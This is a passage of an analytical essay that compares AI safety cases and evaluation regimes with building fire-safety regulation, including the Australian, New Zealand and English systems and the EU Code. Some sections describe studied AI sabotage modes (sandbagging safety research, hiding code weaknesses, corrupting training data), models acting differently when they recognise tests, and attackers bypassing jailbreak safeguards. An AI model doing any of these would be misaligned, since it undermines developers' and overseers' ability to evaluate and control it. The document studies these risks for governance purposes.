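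The next step is to ask whether the extra effort would deter attackers. The calculation resembles the evacuation sum, shown here in a much simplified form with invented figures. Suppose an attack would take a novice 40 weeks without the model and 15 weeks with the model if it had no safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 weeks, the total is 45 weeks, and the model saves the attacker no time. If someone then posts a reliable way around the safeguards online, those 30 weeks might shrink to two, which would cut the total to 17 weeks and save the attacker 23 weeks.

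Clymer and colleagues use curves instead of single figures. One curve relates the time a novice spends to the chance of success, and another describes how long different novices are willing to keep trying. Combining them gives an estimate of the expected harm with and without the model. The developer then compares the difference with a limit set in advance.

The result again depends on a single input, but unlike a resident's reaction time, this one can change in response to the safety measures. Attackers learn from instructions that others post online and look for weaknesses the last test missed. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, using tricks from social media and black markets as real attackers would. The developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the limit. The paper's example allows a month for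 this, a figure it describes as arbitrary.

The example states its assumptions unusually explicitly. It assumes that the red team is more competent on average than the novices it stands in for, that the requests resemble those real attackers would make, and that the model behaves in the tests as it will after release. If any of these assumptions is false, the final estimate may be wrong even if every calculation is correct.

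### When to prefer an argument to a rule

Safety cases cost more than rules to write and to review, so a regulator needs a reason to ask for them. Buhl and colleagues list six conditions that favour them over precise rules:

- Experts don't know which specific actions would make the product safe.
- Changing a rule takes a long time.
- Developers know much more than regulators.
- The product could do serious harm.
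- Few developers would have to comply.
- Those developers can afford the cost.

Most of these conditions fit frontier AI well. Buhl and colleagues are less certain about the level of risk, on which experts disagree, and about whether the number of developers will stay small. The last three conditions rarely hold for an ordinary house, which helps explain why most Australian builders use deemed-to-satisfy solutions.

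The disadvantages remain even where all six conditions hold. Two reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same argument, and a developer has less legal certainty than under a rule. The documents may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a regulator has been too lenient. Buhl and colleagues would also use specific rules for risks that experts understand better, and experience from reviewing safety cases might help in writing those rules. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that have used them for decades, although most practitioners think they do.

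### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the best-known attempts at this kind of argument. In 2025 it released a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might engage in sabotage, meaning harmful actions taken on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, a commentary on the report, describes it as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

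METR (2025) explained in an external review that the report examined nine ways a model might commit sabotage. For example, a model could deliberately do safety research badly, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed that it was low. Anthropic also claimed that the conclusion would hold for future models within a stated scope, which is like extending a fire report to other buildings with the same features.

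In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic says it chose the term "risk report" over "safety case" because it wasn't arguing that it had met a specific target fixed in advance. That was candid, but the report left out the acceptance criterion, which an Australian building designer would have to settle before trying to prove that an alternative solution works.

The 2026 reviews were more mixed. METR assessed two versions of the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, although further analysis would improve some parts. However, METR (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support another claim, that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development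 in any field. METR also raised significant issues with the report's analytical rigour on this claim.

METR's verdict doesn't show that the model was dangerous, just as a fire engineer who can't justify assuming a two-minute reaction time may still have designed a safe corridor. But under the Australian process that engineer would not get approval, because the designer has to prove that the design works. By contrast, Anthropic's model was already in use when METR published its objections in May 2026.

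In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, and that a month had come to seem a long gap. A trust with the power to request an external review had not requested one, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time.

### Criticism from safety researchers

Some researchers in safety assurance, the field that studies how to show that dangerous systems are safe enough, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. In other industries, engineers start the case when they begin the design and update it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development,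 not simply because it passed its tests, so the case for an AI model should also cover choices such as what to leave out of the training data.

They also object to cases that cite test results for a claim without explaining how the results support it. One published example claimed that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and offered evidence, but no argument connecting the two. The same kind of explanation is needed with BR 135, where the temperature readings may be accurate but somebody still has to explain why 15 minutes is long enough for a particular building. Without that explanation, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision the company has already made.

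Their advice on starting early is sound, and the Australian brief is a good example of it. The comparison with aircraft engines is less convincing. Engineers can calculate how a thicker blade will change an engine's strength, but developers can't yet predict in the same way how a change in training data will affect everything a model does. A record of careful decisions would be useful, but the argument for an AI system will have to rely more on testing than the argument for an engine does. Some of the methods would still be familiar to a building designer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the arguments and evidence in earlier work, and its categories include comparisons and structured expert judgement for cases where the empirical evidence is incomplete.

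### Fire models and adaptive attackers

The fire engineer's proof is stronger mainly because fires don't adapt to exploit its mistakes. Engineers can also burn the same stack of timber in front of ten different walls and check their models against the results. They know broadly which scenarios to consider, such as a fire in a flat or a blocked exit, though they can still choose the wrong scenario or an optimistic input.

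An AI evaluator can conclude much less from a clean result. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail. With 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If users later make 10 million attempts of the same kind, as many as 30,000 could succeed without contradicting the test. The calculation also assumes that later attempts resemble the ones in the test, and those of an attacker who has found a new method will not.

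Another uncertainty is elicitation, since a model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for this with a buffer that covers a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, as well as some further training. Once the improvements exceed the buffer, the developer needs a new safety case. Nobody can measure the required buffer as directly as an engineer can measure the width of a staircase.

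Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Building designers have a milder version of this problem, because residents who know about a fire drill in advance may leave faster than they would if an alarm woke them at night. Engineers can hold unannounced drills, whereas AI developers can try to make their tests more realistic but may not know whether the model has still recognised them as tests.

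A similar brief could work for AI, even though the physics doesn't carry over. The EU Code lets a company set its own criteria, but the company and the AI Office could agree beforehand on the red team's skills, its hours and the result that would count as failure. This would stop the company from dismissing a bad result on the grounds that the testers were unrealistically skilled, though it wouldn't make the evidence stronger.

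Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing safety cases now, because the methods will improve only with practice, but they advise against relying on the cases until the methods are more robust. They also think that nobody should release a sufficiently advanced model until its developer can make an adequate case. An Australian designer who can't justify the longer corridor can use the deemed-to-satisfy solution and build a shorter one, but there is no such solution for preventing misuse of a model. The developer would have to withhold the model or narrow the case, for instance by offering the model only to vetted users for a few specific tasks.

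## Comparison with an approved building or model

A fire engineer may be able to show that a building is safe enough without putting a number on "the degree necessary", by comparing it with one the code already accepts. In this method, called proof by equivalence, the engineer analyses the proposed building alongside a reference building, an imaginary version that follows every deemed-to-satisfy provision. The proposal passes if it is at least as safe.

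### Australia's Fire Safety Verification Method

Australia has had a standard procedure for such comparisons since the 2019 edition of its code. The Australian Building Codes Board's *Fire Safety Verification Method Standard 2022* (2022) sets out twelve design scenarios, and the engineer must assess each one that applies to the relevant performance requirements. In some, a fire starts in an escape route, in an empty room near a crowded one, inside a concealed space, or close to people who are asleep. In others, fire spreads to a neighbouring building, up the outside wall, or across the internal linings. The rest cover the worst credible fire, the needs of the fire brigade, sudden collapse, damage to other property, and the failure of a key part of the fire safety system.

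Some scenarios take more work than others. For the blocked escape route, the engineer assumes that nobody can use the main way out and checks whether people need a second one. The worst credible fire requires a smoke model and an evacuation calculation. Conditions become untenable when visibility two metres above the floor drops below ten metres, or five metres in small rooms and near exits, or when the heat exceeds a set dose, though the visibility limit is usually reached first.

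The board prescribed the scenarios so that engineers would be less likely to overlook a critical one. Lange, Torero and colleagues object in *Fire Safety Engineering The Methods Report* that a fixed list can have the opposite effect, because engineers may stop looking once they have worked through it. The board's guidance lets engineers add scenarios, but it can't identify the fires that an unusual building makes possible.

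Comparing escape times alone can also make two designs look equally safe when they aren't. The Australian Building Codes Board's handbook *Fire Safety Verification Method* (2019) gives the example of two fire safety systems that protect everyone when they work and expose two people to untenable conditions when they fail. The reference system works 90 per cent of the time and the proposed one 70 per cent. A calculation that assumes both work shows no difference. When failures are included, the expected number of people exposed per fire is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the reference system and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the proposed one, three times as many.

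### Choosing the reference building

The handbook requires the reference building to have the same floor area, height, use, number of occupants, fire load and distance from the boundary as the proposed building, among other things. Everyone involved in the design brief should agree that it is a reasonable benchmark.

An example in the handbook shows how much the choice of reference building matters. An architect proposes twelve flats on each floor around a single staircase, with front doors up to 12 metres from it, where the deemed-to-satisfy limit is six metres. One possible reference is a smaller block with six flats on each floor, a single staircase and front doors up to six metres from it. The comparison then seems to concern six extra metres of corridor.

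But a compliant building with twelve flats on that floor plan would need two staircases, so the architect is in effect also asking to leave one out. Compared with the smaller block, the proposed building also has twice as many residents on each floor and twice as many expected fires. If every fire endangered the whole floor, the expected number of people in danger would be four times as high.

Some buildings have no suitable reference building. A large cold store would need sprinklers under the deemed-to-satisfy provisions, but sprinklers that work below freezing are expensive and may be unreliable, and their water would freeze on the floor. The Australian Building Codes Board suggests proving the safety of such a building directly, which requires numerical criteria for how well the solution works and how often. For an extremely tall tower, it suggests adding features to the reference building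 that the provisions don't require, such as lifts for evacuation, which implies that the provisions may not be adequate for every building they cover.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The main advantage of a comparison is that the engineer makes many of the same assumptions about both buildings. If an assumption is wrong, it is often wrong for both by about the same amount, and the ranking doesn't change. The Australian Building Codes Board's *Fire Safety Verification Method Data Sheets* (2019) give this as a reason for the comparative approach and advise extra caution when using the same data in an absolute analysis.

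In the proposed long corridor, residents needed 6 minutes to escape: 1.5 for the alarm, 2 to react and 2.5 to walk out. Suppose a compliant corridor has a walk of only 1.5 minutes but ordinary detectors that take 3 minutes, so its residents need 6.5. If people take 5 minutes to react instead of 2, the totals become 9 and 9.5. The proposed corridor is half a minute quicker either way, so the engineer doesn't have to prove how quickly people react.

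An error that affects only one of the buildings doesn't cancel out in the comparison. If the improved detectors take 2.5 minutes instead of 1.5, the proposed total rises from 6 minutes to 7 while the compliant corridor stays at 6.5, and the ranking reverses. The engineer has to test the unfamiliar part of a design most carefully, because it is usually the part that differs from the reference.

The main weakness of this comparison is that a proposal can pass when both buildings are unsafe. In the same example, smoke made the corridor dangerous after 8 minutes. If that is true of both buildings and residents take 5 minutes to react, nobody in either building gets out in time.

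### When the recipe is not safe enough

A comparison with a building that follows the deemed-to-satisfy solution can prove that a design meets the performance requirement only if the solution meets it too. Suppose that in 10,000 fires such a building would fail to protect its residents three times and a proposed design would fail twice. The design passes the comparison, but if the requirement, properly understood, allows only one failure, the design fails twice as often as allowed. If the requirement instead allows five failures, a design that fails four times would be safe enough but would not pass the comparison.

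The Australian Building Codes Board treats deemed-to-satisfy solutions as a record of what the community expects, but advises engineers to check that this holds in each case. Lange and colleagues think the presumption has little support. They trace the limits on escape distances in codes around the world to the evacuation of an Edinburgh theatre in 1911. They argue that deemed-to-satisfy solutions have never been shown to make a building safe outside the class they were written for, and that buildings outside that class are often the ones that need an alternative solution.

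They also cite a trial of the draft verification method. Analysts applied it to several simple buildings that followed the deemed-to-satisfy provisions, and the buildings failed both the method's own acceptance criteria and the board's limits on risk. The criteria or the fire models may have been too strict, so this doesn't prove that the buildings were dangerous. But a comparison could not have revealed the conflict, because it would have started from the assumption that those buildings were safe.

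Lange and colleagues conclude that equivalence "does not work as a concept or in practice". They point out that a longer walk to the exit always takes more time, so on its own it can never be equivalent to a shorter one. Nobody has worked out how much each part of a deemed-to-satisfy solution contributes to the safety of the whole building, either. Their conclusion is too strong for the corridor, where the time lost in walking can be compared with the time saved by the detectors because both are measured in minutes. The objection is much harder to answer when someone proposes to make up for a missing staircase with thicker walls.

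SIS's *Fire Safety Engineering*, a Nordic specification for comparative methods, is more cautious than the Australian approach. It recommends comparison only where accepted solutions already exist for the reference building, and only for one safety objective at a time.

### An absolute method for wildfires

An absolute method compares a design with a fixed limit instead of with another building. *Applying the Concept of Verification in Fire Engineering to the Wildland–Urban Interface* (Penney, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for Australian buildings near bushland. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of five events: a wildfire starts, reaches the edge of the built-up area, enters it, spreads within it, and spreads inside the building. The probability of spread within the built-up area includes allowances for bad construction and for parts of the design that fail later. The engineer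 also multiplies each probability by a safety factor.

In their worked example, a proposed hospital in Queensland, a computer model started more than 4,500 fires across the district, and 52 reached the site. With a safety factor of 1.2, the calculation is:

0.12 × 0.0139 × 1.2 × 0.24 × 1.14 ≈ 0.0005

The limit is 0.08, and the hospital passes because its result is about 150 times lower. Both figures assume extreme fire weather, so neither is a yearly risk.

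The margin is less impressive than it looks because almost all of the 0.24 comes from the two allowances. Fire statistics gave a probability of only 0.0000169 for the fourth event, and without the allowances the result would be about 12,000 times lower. Penney and colleagues set each allowance at a nominal 0.1 and note that other research put the probability of non-compliant construction as high as 0.88.

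The limit is an even bigger problem. The first three factors already multiply to 0.002. If the hospital were certain to catch fire and burn throughout once a wildfire arrived, it would still score only about 0.003 and pass easily. At this site, the score reflects the surrounding bush far more than the hospital. The limit was only an assumption for the example, and a real authority could choose a stricter one, but someone has to choose it. The example also requires the design to be equivalent to a detailed specification in the building code, so a method meant to avoid such comparisons still relies on one.

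### Extending a cladding test with BS 9414

The same question arises on a smaller scale with product tests. Running the full-scale BS 8414 test on every variation of a wall would be slow and expensive, so another British standard, BS 9414, sets rules for applying the results from one wall system to others.

Extending a test result to a similar wall is reliable only if the original wall passed by a large enough margin. Suppose the temperature at the upper sensors rose by 590°C, just under the 600°C limit. A change of panel that increased the rise by 5 per cent would take it to about 620°C, so an almost identical wall would fail. The effects of a change may also depend on the rest of the wall, since insulation that performs well behind one panel may burn differently behind another.

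The Grenfell Tower Inquiry did not want designers to rely on these rules alone. RICS, a professional body for surveyors, says that compliance with BS 9414 is not a substitute for a qualified fire engineer's assessment of the wall. The engineer can consider whether the original test result was good enough for this building, which the rules for extending that result do not address.

### Safe reference models in the EU Code

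AI developers have no hypothetical, fully compliant model to compare with, so Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice uses real models for the comparison. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model and skip some of its duties. The developer compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a new model could qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

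To serve as a reference, a model must normally have been through the full risk assessment. Its developer must have found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to doubt that the risks are acceptable. The company making the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes a company knows this about its own models. For another developer's model, the company would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters, which rules out most competitors' closed models.

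The new model then has to pass three tests:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. A model that knows no more biology than the reference but can operate laboratory equipment might fail here.
- It scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
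- No known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and the developer has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

A reference building follows a public recipe, whereas a reference model only has to satisfy criteria that its own developer wrote. The AI Office needs to have received the reference model's Model Report, but doesn't have to approve it. If the developer assessed the reference model too leniently, the mistake carries over to every model that relies on it, just as the design with two failures in 10,000 benefited from a weak recipe.

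Errors can cancel here, as they do in fire engineering. If poor prompting lowers both models' scores by ten percentage points, the comparison still holds. But suppose both score 40 per cent on a biology benchmark, and better prompting would raise the reference model to 50 and the new one to 65. The new model then passes despite having much more dangerous knowledge than the reference. This could realistically happen even if nobody has trained the model to do well or badly on the benchmark, because newer models may respond to techniques that did not help older ones.

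The duties waived for a similarly safe model include two that involve outside testers. Before release, a developer must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model for the risk, unless it searches and can't find any. After release, it must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning where available and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Waiving these duties saves time and money on minor updates, but outside testers are the people most likely to discover that the developer's comparison was wrong.

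The Code contains a looser comparison for security. It doesn't require a developer to protect a model from theft if anyone can download the parameters of a more capable one. Nobody has to show that the downloadable model is safe. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but each more capable open release can reduce the security required for other companies' models.

### Small increases over a chain of models

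Suppose a developer releases a series of updates, each scoring 2 per cent higher than the last, and treats every increase as minor. If each update could be the reference for the next, the tenth would score about 22 per cent higher than the original (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22) without any update having had a full assessment.

The requirement for a fully assessed reference should prevent this. An update that skipped outside evaluation has not completed the full assessment, so the developer would have to compare every later update with the original model. The third update would be 6 per cent higher than the original, and by the tenth the developer could hardly call the increase minor. The Code doesn't explicitly bar an exempted model from becoming a reference, and a developer might argue that an assessment with permitted omissions is still a full one. But the Code supports the stricter reading, because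 it requires the developer to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment when a reference loses its status.

Even one small increase in a benchmark score can matter more than it appears to. If an attack takes ten separate steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes all ten about 35 per cent of the time. At 92 per cent per step, it completes all ten about 43 per cent of the time, an increase of almost a quarter. The Code covers the increase in risk as well as the score, but a developer that looks only at the benchmark could miss that increase.

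The baseline can also rise legitimately, because any update that passes a full assessment can become the new reference. This is harmless if the developer judges each update against the same fixed limit. If the developer mainly checks whether the new model is much worse than the last, small increases can add up again, even though every update gets a full assessment.

When a reference loses its status, perhaps because an incident shows that its risks were never acceptable, the developer can no longer rely on it for any model. The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. That is generous, since the Code elsewhere considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. During those six months, the developer must still restrict or recall a dependent model as necessary if it finds that the model's own risks are unacceptable.

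### Models marketed before the Code

A model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can be a reference without a Model Report or a full assessment under the Code, provided it meets the other conditions. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time, and all three could qualify.

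Some exception was probably unavoidable, because no model could have completed an assessment under rules that didn't yet exist. Australia did much the same when it made its older building regulations the benchmark for new designs. But those regulations had been in force through decades of fires, while the newest AI models had been in use for only a few months.

The exception matters less for the most capable new models, which score too far above those of early 2025 to pass the benchmark test. It is more useful for smaller, cheaper models that match the older ones. These may be just as safe as the older models, but their developers could skip outside evaluation by citing a reference model that had never been through the Code's assessment either. The exception also doesn't expire, so a developer could still rely on a model from early 2025 in 2030, provided nobody had found reasonable grounds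 to doubt the older model's safety.

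## Who checks compliance

A council officer can check a wall's fire rating by reading a test certificate. The longer corridor is much harder to check. Its designer may be a specialist with a smoke model and months to prepare, and the officer has to be able to argue that two minutes is too short a reaction time for sleeping residents, even when the specialist disagrees. An officer who can't follow the argument can only refuse every unusual design or trust whoever submits it. If most officers choose trust, few will enforce the performance requirement.

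The checker needs enough knowledge to find the weak point in an expert's case and enough independence to reject the case. New Zealand introduced a performance-based building code without ensuring that its checkers had either.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules through the Building Act 1991, and the new code came into force on 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the purpose was to help the economy by making innovation easier in a large industry. Under the Act, owners could take their plans to the council or hire a private building certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept. A new national body, the Building Industry Authority, approved the certifiers, who competed with the councils for work.

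The code required outside walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and house frames to last at least 50 years. During the 1990s, a Mediterranean style became popular, with smooth plastered walls and narrow eaves or none. Builders often applied the plaster to polystyrene or fibre-cement sheets and fixed these straight to the frame, with no cavity behind them. Traditional weatherboard walls also let in some rain, but it could usually drain away or dry out. Water that got behind the new claddings through a crack or a badly sealed window stayed against the timber. Much of that timber was untreated pine, which rotted.

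These combinations of cladding, frame and window had no long track record in New Zealand's weather. At the final inspection, a certifier could see that the finish was neat, but not whether the sealant around the windows would still work ten years later.

*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion, or about 6 per cent of the country's annual output. Other estimates went as high as NZ$33 billion, assuming 110,000 homes would each cost an average of NZ$300,000 to repair or replace.

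Many owners had trouble finding anyone who could compensate them. Building companies had often closed by the time the rot appeared. Certifiers had to carry insurance, but insurers stopped covering leaks and certifiers went out of business. The councils still existed, and a court could make one liable party pay the whole bill, so ratepayers covered a large share of the compensation. The law also gave owners only ten years from the building work to sue, although the frame was supposed to last 50.

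### How much of the blame belongs to the code

Zuccollo and Hensen report that earlier reviews had concluded that the performance-based legislation itself failed. Many people see New Zealand as the standard example of how not to regulate by outcomes. Peter May, an American political scientist, put more weight on accountability in his 2003 *Law & Policy* article on the leaky buildings, arguing that the reform gave the industry flexibility in how it built without making people sufficiently accountable for the results.

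The history of the timber supports May. A 1995 revision of the national timber standard allowed untreated pine in wall frames, and the Building Industry Authority later accepted that standard in its deemed-to-satisfy solution for durability. A builder could therefore use untreated pine by following official instructions, without proposing an alternative solution, and a purely prescriptive code could have contained the same mistake. The claddings are better evidence against the reform, because it made it easier for new products to reach the market, as intended.

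Another explanation is that the reformers expected too much of insurers and courts. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* distinguishes risk, which people can estimate, from uncertainty, which they can't, and argues that the reformers underestimated both. Insurance and lawsuits were poor at identifying the main causes of leaks and putting a price on them. Insurers need a record of losses to set premiums, and a new type of wall had none. Local authorities also applied the code separately, and feedback from building sites to the people who could change the rules was weak. An inspector who found a rotten frame in Auckland might have no reliable way to warn one in Wellington.

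The government kept the required outcomes but changed almost all the rules and institutions around them. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the first regime as having "demonstrably failed" and its 2004 replacement as still performance-based but more conservative. The Building Act 2004 abolished the Building Industry Authority, gave its work to a government department and phased out private certifiers. The government also required councils to be accredited before they could approve building work and introduced licensing for designers and builders. Officials rewrote the acceptable solution for weatherproofing, which now scores a house on features such as height, wind exposure and eave width, and calls for a drained cavity behind many claddings if the score is high enough.

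The checkers and the deemed-to-satisfy solutions changed at the same time, so no later improvement could show which had mattered more. Weak accountability still looks like the larger cause, since it let through both a bad deemed-to-satisfy solution and untested alternatives. But the code made that weakness much more damaging. While a lenient certifier could overlook bad workmanship even under a list of permitted walls, an open requirement also allowed the certifier to approve a type of wall that was bound to fail.

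### Certifiers and their customers before Grenfell

Building control officers in England could use certificates to assess unfamiliar products. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) assessed construction products for their manufacturers and issued certificates describing how they performed. LABC, which represents council building control departments, also issued certificates, partly to get products through building control quickly. Officers didn't have to accept either kind, but a certificate saved them from studying the fire tests.

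The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the BBA had an "ingrained willingness to cultivate customers" at the expense of high standards. In 2008 the BBA certified K15, an insulation board made by Kingspan, without assessing its manufacture, its testing or its behaviour in fire. The certificate gave K15 a Class 0 surface rating, for which the BBA had no test data. Until December 2013, the BBA in effect let Kingspan write the certificate's passages about fire. At Kingspan's suggestion, the first two versions referred designers to the company for advice on using K15 on buildings over 18 metres, so designers of the tallest and most dangerous buildings had to rely on the manufacturer instead of an independent check.

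The certifiers lacked expertise as well as independence. For some years nobody at the BBA had any real expertise in how materials behave in fire. The staff who drafted LABC's certificates mostly didn't understand the BS 8414 cladding test, and assumed that if one complete wall passed, the insulation inside it was suitable for tall buildings in general. The manufacturers also deceived both organisations, but the inquiry concluded that robust processes at the BBA would have prevented this.

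The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was also supposed to notice such failings. It assesses the organisations that test and certify products, including the BBA and the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran BS 8414 tests. Between 2008 and 2016, UKAS assessors watched BRE carry out only one of these tests. When Kingspan withdrew several test reports on K15, the construction press covered it, but UKAS didn't find out until an employee came across an article in March 2021.

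UKAS then sent an assessor to BRE. He found no evidence that BRE had run tests incorrectly, but he found weak documentation and internal audits. He recommended that UKAS consider suspending part of BRE's accreditation if the problems recurred. BRE objected. UKAS replaced his report with a milder one without consulting him, then withdrew the milder report and left the matter to the next routine assessment. The same assessor made many adverse findings in that assessment, but by then the discussion was about BRE's current performance, and his observations about its past carried less weight.

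The inquiry thought UKAS had left "a great deal to trust". UKAS also had little power, because it could only suspend or withdraw accreditation, which was voluntary. A second checker does little good if it depends on the first checker to report its own mistakes.

The inquiry also examined the National House Building Council, which sold building control services to much of the housing market. The council was unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how many tall buildings had combustible insulation. The inquiry saw an "irreconcilable tension" between regulation and commerce. The government still decided not to give testing and certification to the new construction regulator that the inquiry had proposed, so private companies will continue to do this work. Osborne Clarke's *The Built Environment* explains that giving the regulator this work would also have created a conflict of interest,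 because it would have set the rules and policed its own compliance with them.

### The 2026 review of English building control

The inquiry asked for an independent panel to consider whether people with a commercial interest should perform building control at all. Dame Judith Hackitt, who had reviewed the English system in 2018, chaired the panel. In its report, published on 20 May, she wrote that nobody designing a system from first principles would allow builders "to choose their own regulator" (Building Control Independent Panel, 2026).

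England has allowed this since the Building Act 1984. Nearly 250 council authorities now compete with about 80 private firms. A 2022 law removed the choice for high-rise and other higher-risk buildings but left it in place for most building work. The panel found that competition can push fees below what a proper inspection costs. Some standard houses got a single inspection, on completion, and structural defects went undetected. A private firm that discovers a breach can't order the builder to stop. It has to hand the project back to the council and lose the client, and the panel heard that some firms delay the handover.

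Public checkers have conflicts of interest too. A council may be both the client for a large housing project and the authority that approves it, as Kensington and Chelsea was at Grenfell Tower. The panel therefore proposed a smaller number of large public bodies, independent of the councils, to make regulatory decisions and issue completion certificates, rather than returning all the work to councils. Councils and private firms could still carry out inspections and advise clients. At first a builder could state a preference for a particular council or firm, but the public body would choose. In the long run, it would allocate the work according to competence, capacity and risk.

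Several of the panel's other recommendations deal with incentives more directly. The panel would let private firms issue stop notices, so they would not have to give up a client before anyone could act. It also asked the government to consider minimum inspections at predictable danger points, such as foundations and drainage, with fees that cover the visits. Inspectors would then have a set list of checks, and no firm could win business by offering to skip one.

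The government accepted the panel's "overarching diagnosis" the same day and promised further analysis, with consultation where necessary (UK government, *Building Control Independent Panel report*, 2026). Jessica Tresham, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the government said in July it agreed with the panel's principles, but that the single construction regulator that would oversee the new bodies is not expected before 2028. On 20 October the minister Florence Eshalomi told an MP that a full response would come "in due course" (UK Parliament, *Sewers*, 2026), and for now most builders can still choose who checks their work.

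Reorganisation won't supply more inspectors. The panel estimates a current shortage of around 2,000 and expects 1,500 more inspectors to retire by 2035. Eshalomi said the government had made £55 million available to build up the workforce. That is £27,500 for each missing inspector, probably less than it costs to employ one for a year. WCPP's *International review of regulatory models for building safety* suggests that a regulator's organisational form may matter less than whether it has the resources to monitor, analyse data, solve problems and impose sanctions.

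### The AI Office, outside evaluators and auditors

In the EU, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff in five units, one of which dealt with AI safety. The total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and much of the office's work concerned research and innovation. The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 companies to be covered, so the number of staff per company is high by the standards of building control. But each case is far harder to assess than a house, and the companies can pay the same specialists much more. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but this helps only if such experts are available.

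The Code of Practice also relies on outside evaluators. Its Appendix 3.5 requires a developer to have them test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. They need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and adequate security, and must agree to keep commercial secrets. A developer is exempt if its model counts as similarly safe to a reference model. It is also exempt if it looks early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

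This second exemption allows less checking when evaluators are scarce. An Australian designer who can't find a fire engineer has to build the shorter corridor, whereas a developer who can't find an evaluator may release the model based on its own tests and a wider safety margin, the width of which it chooses. Some exception is reasonable, since otherwise a few evaluators could hold up every release in Europe, but the Code could have required a more limited release until an evaluator was available.

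Even if a developer finds an evaluator, the check may not be thorough, because the developer appoints the evaluator and controls much of the access. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that an outsider who can only send prompts to a model gets an incomplete picture. The outsider can't tell how far a safe answer depends on training or on a filter, or easily find out whether the company changed the model after the test.

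Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A competent security auditor can check whether a developer encrypted its model's parameters as promised, but judging whether the promised safeguards are good enough requires an expert qualified to reject them. If the audits check only whether developers kept their promises, a company with a weak safety framework could pass every year.

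Even a good evaluator may be unable to act on what it finds. METR could publish its objections to Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6, but it had no power to restrict the model. Hadfield describes a proposal for a national register that would give a government this power. Developers would have to disclose confidentially how they trained their most advanced models, what tests they ran and what risks they know about. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so officials could stop most commercial use by suspending a model's registration.

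### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, makes a more ambitious proposal to create an industry of private regulators that check compliance. In the version Hadfield published in 2026, the government sets the outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a non-state group to develop a biological weapon than it is without AI. The government then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profit organisations. Each sets its own tests and technical requirements for reaching the outcome, and every developer must sign up with one. The government treats a developer as in good standing if its private regulator does.

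In building-law terms, each private regulator would write its own deemed-to-satisfy provisions and check that its clients followed them, and the state would check whether the provisions worked. Hadfield argues that this would correct two weaknesses in present AI rules. The first is that developers and industry standards bodies now largely decide how much risk is acceptable, which should be a public decision. The second is that governments can't specify good tests because the science is missing. Competing private regulators could attract the money and talent to develop that science.

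A partial precedent in American finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for firms that trade securities and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. But the Authority has no competitors, so a firm that finds it too strict can't move to another regulator.

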